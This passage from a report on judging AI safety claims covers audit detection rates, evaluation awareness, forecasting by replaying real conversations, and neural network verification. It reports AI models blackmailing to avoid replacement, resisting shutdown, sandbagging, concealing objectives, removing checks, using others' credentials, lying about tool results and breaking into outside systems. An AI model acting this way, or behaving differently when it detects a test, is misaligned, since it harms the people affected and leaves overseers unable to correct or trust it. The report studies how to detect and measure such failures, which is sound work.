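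Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tries to hire and deceive a worker through the website TaskRabbit. People who repeat it usually leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the lack of control conditions. In some experiments, a model told to reach a goal at all costs sometimes carries on after it is told to shut down. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If it wavers as much over desserts, the shutdown result may show only that models handle contradictory instructions badly. They also object that the studies lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming and use words such as "pretending", which imply more than the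 data support. They add that some studies avoid these faults, and that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports how evaluators replied. Aengus Lynch led a study at Anthropic in which models, facing replacement, blackmailed a fictional employee. He said his team had deliberately removed harmless ways to avoid replacement until blackmail looked like the best option, though a model could still have accepted being replaced. The study was meant to show people what the danger looks like. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, objected to being grouped with the weaker studies. His own work compared a model's behaviour with and without the information that refusals would lead to retraining, and the Institute's paper acknowledges this as a strong control. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study,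 agreed that the field needs more training in experimental design, but said that capabilities change so fast that quick, less rigorous exploration will remain necessary.

Lynch's defence works for the claim that a model can be brought to blackmail someone, but many readers took the study to show what models tend to do, and the defence doesn't work for that claim. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right questions are how likely a behaviour is, what makes it likelier and by what mechanism.

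For the office agent, a control would be the same task with an equally confusing request about a lunch menu instead of salaries. If the agent sends the menu to the wrong people just as often, the fault is probably carelessness with recipients. The salary leak counts against the developer's claim either way, because the claim is about actions, not motives. But knowing the cause helps predict where the next leak will happen and choose a fix.

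### What an empty search proves

Red teams often find nothing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. How reassuring this is depends on the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found such a fault if there was one.

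Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an assessor gives the office agent a 5% chance of having a serious hidden fault before the search begins. Let $d$ be the detection probability, and assume that the red team never raises a false alarm. A clean result can then come about in two ways: the agent has no fault (95%), or it has one and the team missed it ($5\% \times (1-d)$). The chance of a fault after a clean result is

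$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05\,(1-d)}{0.05\,(1-d) + 0.95}$$

Suppose there is a 5% probability that a system has a serious fault, and a red team finds none. If the team had an 80% chance of detecting such a fault, the probability falls to $0.01/0.96$, or about 1%. If it had a 30% chance, the probability falls to $0.035/0.985$, or about 3.6%. Both teams would report "no serious faults found", even though the weaker search reduces the original probability by less than a third.

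Repeating a weak search helps only if different attempts miss different faults. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of having a serious fault, and each search has an independent 50% chance of finding it. Ten clean searches would reduce the chance of a fault to about 1 in 20,000. If the method instead always finds half of all serious faults and never finds the other half, a single search still has a 50% chance of finding the fault, but the chance of a fault is about 2.6% after one clean search and remains there after ten. A second team with different tools and ideas about what could go wrong is therefore more useful than a second run by the first team.

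False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence. If the team flags a share $f$ of faultless systems, the 0.95 in the formula becomes $0.95(1-f)$. When $f$ equals $d$, the team flags faulty and faultless systems equally often, so a clean result does not change the 5%.

### Measuring detection with planted faults

Nobody can directly measure the probability that an audit detects a real fault, because nobody has a list of the faults that every audit missed. Researchers therefore plant faults and ask auditors who don't know what the faults are to find them.

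In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a red-teaming exercise with a model trained to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. All four teams examined the same model, so the result suggests how often skilled teams find that fault but is little evidence of how often they find other faults. People also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

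AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent and uses many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for one country's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models. The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

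| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best set of tools, all models | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest type of model, average over tools | 22.2% |

If these detection probabilities applied to the office agent and there were no false alarms, a clean result would lower the 5% to about 2.2% with the best tools, but only to 3.9% with the average tools on the hardest type of model.

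The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools for reading a model's internals, which had been very important in Anthropic's earlier experiment, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model. On models with the more effective training against confession, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. The agent also had blind spots of the kind that repeated runs don't fix. Using ordinary chat, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. An average over 14 behaviours can therefore be very different from the chance of detecting the one that worries the assessor.

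The agent in AuditBench knew that every model had something to find, so its scores don't reflect the risk of false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included harmless models to test for this risk. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their true abilities in tests. The team gave the three harmless models odd habits to mislead the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models and cleared one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two of five right. Taylor and colleagues warn that a single team and so few models can't yield a detection rate, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that false alarms are rare.

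Small samples also limit the more encouraging results. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught three saboteurs out of three. A method with a detection probability of only 37% would do that about 5% of the time, so the result supports, with 95% confidence, only a detection probability of at least 37%. At 37%, an audit that found nothing would lower the 5% chance of a fault to 3.2%. To support a detection probability of at least 80% with the same confidence, auditors would have to find 14 planted faults out of 14.

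These calculations also assume that planted faults are a fair sample of real ones, which they may not be. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant faults leaves traces, which could make their models easier to audit than a model whose fault arose gradually. The faults in Taylor's exercise may be harder to find than natural ones, since a team designed them to fool the auditors. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also do better. A developer who quotes a detection probability should say which faults it planted and why the agent's real faults would resemble them.

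### What the laboratories say about their own audits

In its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers its audits more informative about a model that pursues bad goals across many situations than about one that misbehaves only in narrow circumstances, because the first kind gives auditors many chances to notice. For the narrow kind, Anthropic relies more on trial use inside the company and on monitoring.

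Anthropic's own exercises fit this account. In the most recent one, researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only under particular conditions. The audit missed this behaviour, though the company's monitoring caught it. Anthropic says that its audits succeeded in all earlier exercises, but one of those successes was an automated audit that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and only one earlier exercise involved a model extensively optimised to be hard to catch. This record should give the office agent's developer limited reassurance, because if the agent fails in 1 of 100,000 tasks, its failures are probably of the narrow kind that the latest audit missed.

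Anthropic has since reported that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe. Audits had shown milder forms of the same behaviour, but none had included the type of situation in which the incidents occurred. Anthropic has added tests for that type of situation and thinks other gaps probably remain.

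OpenAI is trying to close such gaps with automated auditors, AI agents with a lot of computing power that change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch how it responds and adapt the next attempt. They look for failures that are too rare to show up in routine use or too serious to wait for. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Any of these would concern an employer who buys the office agent. When a finding reveals a gap in the company's standard tests, researchers confirm it and build a test that stays the same, so they can compare models and check whether a fix works.

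The examples show that such failures occur, but they don't include a detection probability, so it would be hard to interpret a search by these auditors that found nothing. OpenAI says it plans to make the auditors a core source of evidence for its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) as the work matures. It also acknowledges that no one can test a model in every situation, that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. An auditor's detection probability on version 1 of the office agent therefore needs to be measured again for version 2.

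## Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour after release

Even if the office agent completes 300,000 test tasks without an unauthorised action, it may behave worse once customers have it. Customers may give it tasks that differ from those in the test. The software around the model may also differ, for example because the test used an imitation mail server. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour.

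A claim about a model can become false when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same, as in the earlier example of an agent that fails only on terminal tasks. How a conversation develops matters as well as its subject. Business Standard describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests miss failures that develop gradually. In the paper's example, a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner, and each question looks harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

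The technical environment includes everything the model's actions depend on, such as tools, files, network connections and working time. In July 2026, OpenAI described failures by a model built for long tasks and reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An office test that ends after ten minutes would miss this problem. A mock office where every tool works is also too easy a test, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper.

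### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between a model recognising a test, mentioning this in its reasoning and acting on it. Many current models write out a chain of thought before answering, so researchers can search it for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

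Researchers can also ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which leading models did this better than chance, though the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers instead trained a simple classifier to make the distinction from the internal activity of each of six open-weight models (models anyone can download). At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a transcript is a test, but not that the models use it.

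Researchers can train a model to leave a visible marker when it takes a situation for a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses work that used type hints, optional labels in computer code, as the marker. If the hints appear but the model's reasoning never mentions a test, the model has recognised one without saying so. Because researchers trained this habit into the model, the results may not show how an ordinary model behaves.

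Williams and colleagues compared three measures on conversations produced by GPT-5.2. The first was whether a separate copy of the model, when asked, classed the conversation as a test. The second was whether the reasoning included a statement that the model was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. The third was "metagaming", the term Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* for reasoning about how someone grades or oversees the task, whether or not the model believes it is in a test.

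| Source of conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics examination | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Some of its apparent mistakes on real conversations involved users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The high figures in the first column show that the model can spot a test when asked, but it may not have been thinking about tests while it worked. On the mathematics questions, it seldom reasoned about grading.

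An assessor can calculate how much the evidence from tests could weaken if the system recognises them. Suppose the office agent recognises 99% of its test tasks and always behaves well when it does. Then only 3,000 of the 300,000 clean tasks show how it behaves when it takes the work to be real. The upper confidence bound on its rate of misbehaviour in such work is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the claimed rate.

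### Which way the results shift

That calculation assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test, but the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* surveys several relevant studies. In one, researchers altered the models' internal sense of being tested, and safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions from model to model. In another, adding or removing reasoning about the test changed how often models took covert actions. In a third, the same kind of intervention had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

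Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in production (real use after release), the opposite of the gap most people worry about. The gap was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

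An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results. Telling it what the test was for improved them substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work.

OpenAI reported in a December 2026 post that models that metagame a lot respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were still useful for ranking models, but the absolute rates are harder to rely on. Production cases of the same kind can still be easier, which might explain part of the gap, and all of this evidence comes from one company. The office agent's developer could not use this evidence to excuse a failed test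 unless it had measured the same gap for its own agent.

In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand its monitoring better, than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model could then underperform on purpose, for example to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic. Because it can't measure perfectly whether a model recognises a test, it also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release.

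As models become more capable, they may need more realistic tests. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra. The think tank IAPS argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that independent evaluators lack the time and model access needed for rigorous testing.

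### Replaying real conversations with the new model

One way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real use. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation, and introduced it publicly in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues set out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
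2. Have the new model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a scoring procedure for every known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each occurs. The rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

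The method replaces only one reply per conversation, so it misses cases where the new model would have led the user in a different direction over ten messages. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, though one would expect them to help in cases like Anthropic's romance scam example.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about the results of a tool. Another language model, GPT-5, did the scoring. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, since the outcomes already existed.

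The researchers filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, which guards against adjusting the forecasts to fit them. However, only the March forecasts were made before the release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

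Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing method, "Challenging Prompts", which uses prompts from real conversations that provoked misbehaviour. They checked whether each method correctly predicted if a type of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new model. Across three launches, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

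The difference is a little less striking than it looks. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, where the prompts provoked no failures from either model and so did not indicate which way the rate would change. The simulation also had a built-in advantage because it compared simulated rates for a model and its predecessor, so any constant bias in the simulation cancelled out.

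Across 60 pairs of behaviour and launch, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accurate forecasting, because the behaviours range from a few cases per 100,000 replies to several hundred, and anyone who knows roughly which are common will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecasts and outcomes, compared with about 0.87 when the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, are used as the forecasts.

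The researchers therefore also tested the forecasts against the assumption that nothing changes. They scored each forecast by how surprising it makes the outcome. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the behaviour turns up in $K$ of $N$ replies, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. The simulation beat the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it had the smaller error for 8 of 11 behaviours, and where the rate changed less, for only 3 of 9.

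OpenAI argues that the large changes are the ones that matter for a release decision, which is reasonable. The difficulty is that nobody knows before release which rates will change. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
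| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that this would almost disappear, but its rate tripled, which made the forecast 21 times too low. Five forecasts differed from the previous rate by more than a factor of two, and in two of those cases (calculator hacking and invented facts) the real rate moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

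The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, had lower scores than Challenging Prompts for 7 of 9 types of content and lower scores than the previous rate for 11 of 20 behaviours. Neither result was statistically significant. After the April improvements, the advantage over Challenging Prompts became clear, but the researchers later corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods. With the corrected figures, the forecasts did better than Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 types of content ($p = 0.047$). The researchers advise against treating this as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

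Openness about these corrections counts in the method's favour. OpenAI puts the method's median error at a factor of 1.5. For the office agent, an error of that size would turn 1 in 100,000 into about 1 in 67,000, which many customers could accept. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would turn it into 1 in 4,800.

### Where the errors came from, and what the simulation misses

After a release, the researchers can separate the effect of different inputs from that of a different technical environment. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's failure rate when it replies to conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. This is the forecast. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its rate in the same simulation on conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 itself, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

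$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first fraction is the error from changing only the conversations, and the second is the error from changing only the surroundings. These two errors can partly cancel, so a forecast may be close to correct even when both are present.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since removed that difference. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what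 users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of the same product, so users had little reason to change their habits. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence about a model with quite new abilities. The office agent's first customers would be moving from no agent to an agent, and there would be no earlier conversations to replay.

Inputs also change even when the model stays the same. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the product's instructions during those weeks may be partly responsible. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations may be better.

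Rare behaviour falls below what the simulation can measure. OpenAI puts the floor at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For entirely new kinds of misbehaviour the floor is higher. When the researchers searched 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed that their search would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, each may have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

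$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] \le 0.005$$

This holds for rates $\theta$ of about 1 in 35,000 or more, at which at least 20 cases would be expected. If a new kind of unauthorised action occurred at exactly the rate the office agent's developer claims, 1 in 100,000, seven cases would be expected, and the search could easily miss them. The assumption about what the search detects is also largely untested. The researchers know of only one new misbehaviour in the period studied, calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1. A simulation run afterwards found it, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

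The main study also left out much of the traffic that resembles office work. It used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and excluded business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, temporary chats, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions would cover almost all the work of an agent that handles a company's files and email.

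A separate experiment dealt with agents, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases without these aids and in 49.5% with them; chance would be 50%. The simulated failure rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones.

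This is the most relevant part of the work for the office agent, but it comes from one company's programmers, and the paper gives predictions for the next model, GPT-5.5, without reporting the outcomes. OpenAI's December post adds that a small inconsistency in an invented tool response can still reveal the simulation. This risk seems small so far for chat, where GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones.

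Outside assessors usually have no access to a company's user conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) present this as a method that governments and independent researchers could use. It would give them a rough check on a chatbot, but no comparable test exists yet for agents.

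### Can the developer predict its own model?

An assessor can also test how well the developer understands its model. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, proposed this in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), calling it a "prediction evaluation". The developer submits its test results to a regulator, which writes new tests of the same general kind. The developer gets a detailed description of the new tests but can't run them. It predicts whether the model will succeed at each, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. If the developer does little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations, and the regulator might demand more tests or closer monitoring, or refuse the release.

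The regulator could ask the office agent's developer to predict whether the agent will succeed at each of 50 new tasks, chosen so that it fails about half of them. Someone guessing at random would get 32 or more right about 3% of the time, so 32 correct predictions would be fair evidence of some understanding. Ordinary tasks would be a poor test if the agent fails only 1 in 100,000 of them, because a developer could be right almost every time by always predicting success, without understanding the agent. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size, which would reveal when a high score doesn't require understanding.

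Chan raises some objections himself. A developer that doubts its results could run more tests, and if those also go well, perhaps it doesn't matter that some results surprised it. Developers may also all predict such results badly, or all about equally well, in which case the scores wouldn't help a regulator tell them apart. And if regulators penalise a developer more for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it, it will learn to exaggerate. To discourage this, Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalising consistent exaggeration over many tests.

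The case for running more tests is strongest when tests are cheap. When they are expensive, or when the worry is about situations nobody has thought of, the developer's record of predicting the results of new tests is useful. But a prediction evaluation compares tests with other tests. If the agent behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, a developer could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about real use. The last step of Deployment Simulation avoids this problem by comparing the forecast with the agent's behaviour after release, though this can't be done before release.

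### Earlier claims and what happened next

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's later account, its standard tests had gone well and users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns.

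None of the three gaps explains this failure well. The trial involved real users and the real product, and nothing suggests that the model behaved well because it was being tested. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, blames the release and the agent incidents of 2026 on the same habit of training models until their surface behaviour looks right. Whether or not that is fair, the assessor's only evidence about the behaviour that went wrong was the testers' doubts, which were not quantified. An assessor should ask for such doubts in writing, and ask which test would have detected the problem if the testers were right.

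Before the agent incidents of July 2026, developers had made broader claims. In a heading in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic claimed "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and "limited context-dependent misalignment". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found several of the supporting claims weak and asked for deeper study of evaluation awareness. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use, so its judgement was only partly a prediction.

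Anthropic then disclosed intrusions into outside systems that its audits had given no warning of. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), describes three incidents in which models hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

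It is hard to say whether the February claims were wrong. Three intrusions are not a catastrophe, and "limited context-dependent misalignment" could describe models that misbehave mainly in hacking exercises. A claim that fits both a summer with no incidents and one with three intrusions is hard for an assessor to check. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asks which models, dates and types of test were covered by the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Three incidents in that many runs would be about 1 in 47,000, but the rate means little unless we know how many runs gave the model a way to reach outside systems.

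OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reported that a model in limited internal use had failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is some evidence that results on tests based on real incidents carry over to real use.

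In the same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari notes that OpenAI described the models as intent on solving the test and looking for its answers, but didn't conclude that they had recognised that it was a test. It would therefore be premature to call the attack a case of evaluation awareness. The technical environment failed, because a test that was supposed to be isolated had a route to real systems.

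The blogger thezvi, commenting on OpenAI's report, thought none of the behaviour was really unexpected. Many people did expect some agent to do something like this eventually. But an assessor judging a particular agent needs to know which actions to expect and how often, and a general expectation of trouble doesn't provide that.

### When the model is never released

Claims can be compared with outcomes only for models that are released. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision may well have been right, but it means nobody will find out how the model would have behaved with customers. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is a different model, so its record can't settle that question.

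Blocking a model's release distorts an assessor's track record, because no one can observe what the model would have done. Suppose an assessor judges ten models, blocks four as too dangerous and releases six, one of which causes serious harm. The assessor was right about five of the released models and wrong about one. There is no evidence about the other four, so it may have been right about anything from five to nine of the ten. Anyone who judges the assessor by this record will see models it wrongly released but none it wrongly blocked, and so will see only the mistakes that call for more caution. Developers of the blocked models will insist that theirs were safe, but they can't prove it.

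A developer can recover part of the missing information about a shelved model by using it internally under close monitoring, or by having it reply to later conversations in a simulation. Neither method measures how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The assessor would have to estimate the simulation's likely error from models that were released, which looked safer to begin with.

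## What can be proved about a learned system in advance

A formal guarantee covers untested cases directly, whereas tests and red-teaming support claims about them only by inference from tested ones. The guarantee consists of a property, a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a proof that the property holds in that model for every input in a stated set. For instance, an engineer can prove that a lift's controller never opens the doors between floors, using a model in which the floor sensors always work. If a sensor breaks, the proof is still valid for the model but no longer applies to that lift.

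For the office agent, the set would contain every task that staff might give it, and the model would have to include the language model, the tools and the office. Even the property is hard to write down, since nobody engineers such systems line by line to a full behavioural specification, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Researchers have made the most progress with properties that concern only a network's numerical inputs and outputs.

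### Bounding a small network by hand

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so anyone can work out limits on its output. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Take this tiny network:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(0.5 - x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, follows the range of possible values through each step. Both $x - 0.5$ and $0.5 - x$ lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 0.5, and their sum lies between 0 and 1. This proves that $y$ is at most 1 for infinitely many inputs at once.

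The bound is sound, meaning that no input produces an output above it, but it is loose. The output $y$ is just the distance between $x$ and 0.5, so its true maximum is 0.5. The method added two maxima that can't occur together, since one occurs at $x = 1$ and the other at $x = 0$. If the safety limit were 0.8, the network would be safe, but this method couldn't prove it.

One remedy is to split the problem. When $x$ is at most 0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 0.5. When $x$ is at least 0.5, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 0.5. So $y$ never exceeds 0.5. Another remedy is to use a straight line as the upper bound instead of a single number. For $z$ between −0.5 and 0.5, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the line $(z + 0.5)/2$, which gives

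$$y \le \frac{x}{2} + \frac{1 - x}{2} = 0.5$$

The $x$ cancels because the lines record that one term shrinks as the other grows.

The best current verifiers combine the two remedies. They calculate straight-line bounds and, where these are too loose, split the problem, either by halving a range of inputs or by treating a ReLU's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. They continue until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. At worst, each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, which is why the network's size matters so much.

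### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition shows what these tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams, 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

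A typical problem is to determine whether an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel changes slightly, or whether a 300-neuron network for avoiding aircraft collisions gives acceptable advice over a range of flight conditions. The networks ranged in size from 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. The upper figure gives too favorable a picture, because it comes from one network with 18 problems, some of which let only a single pixel change. The competition also included transformers, the architecture that language models use, but these classified images and had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

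Training a network to be easy to verify can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one network that classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier proved that the answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another 6.6% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classified only 57.2% correctly and was provably right for 35.5%.

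Verifiers also contain bugs. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported results from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them. An assessor who receives a "verified" network should ask for such proofs too, especially now that AI writes some of the verifiers. The second-place tool, for example, was built with Claude Code in two months.

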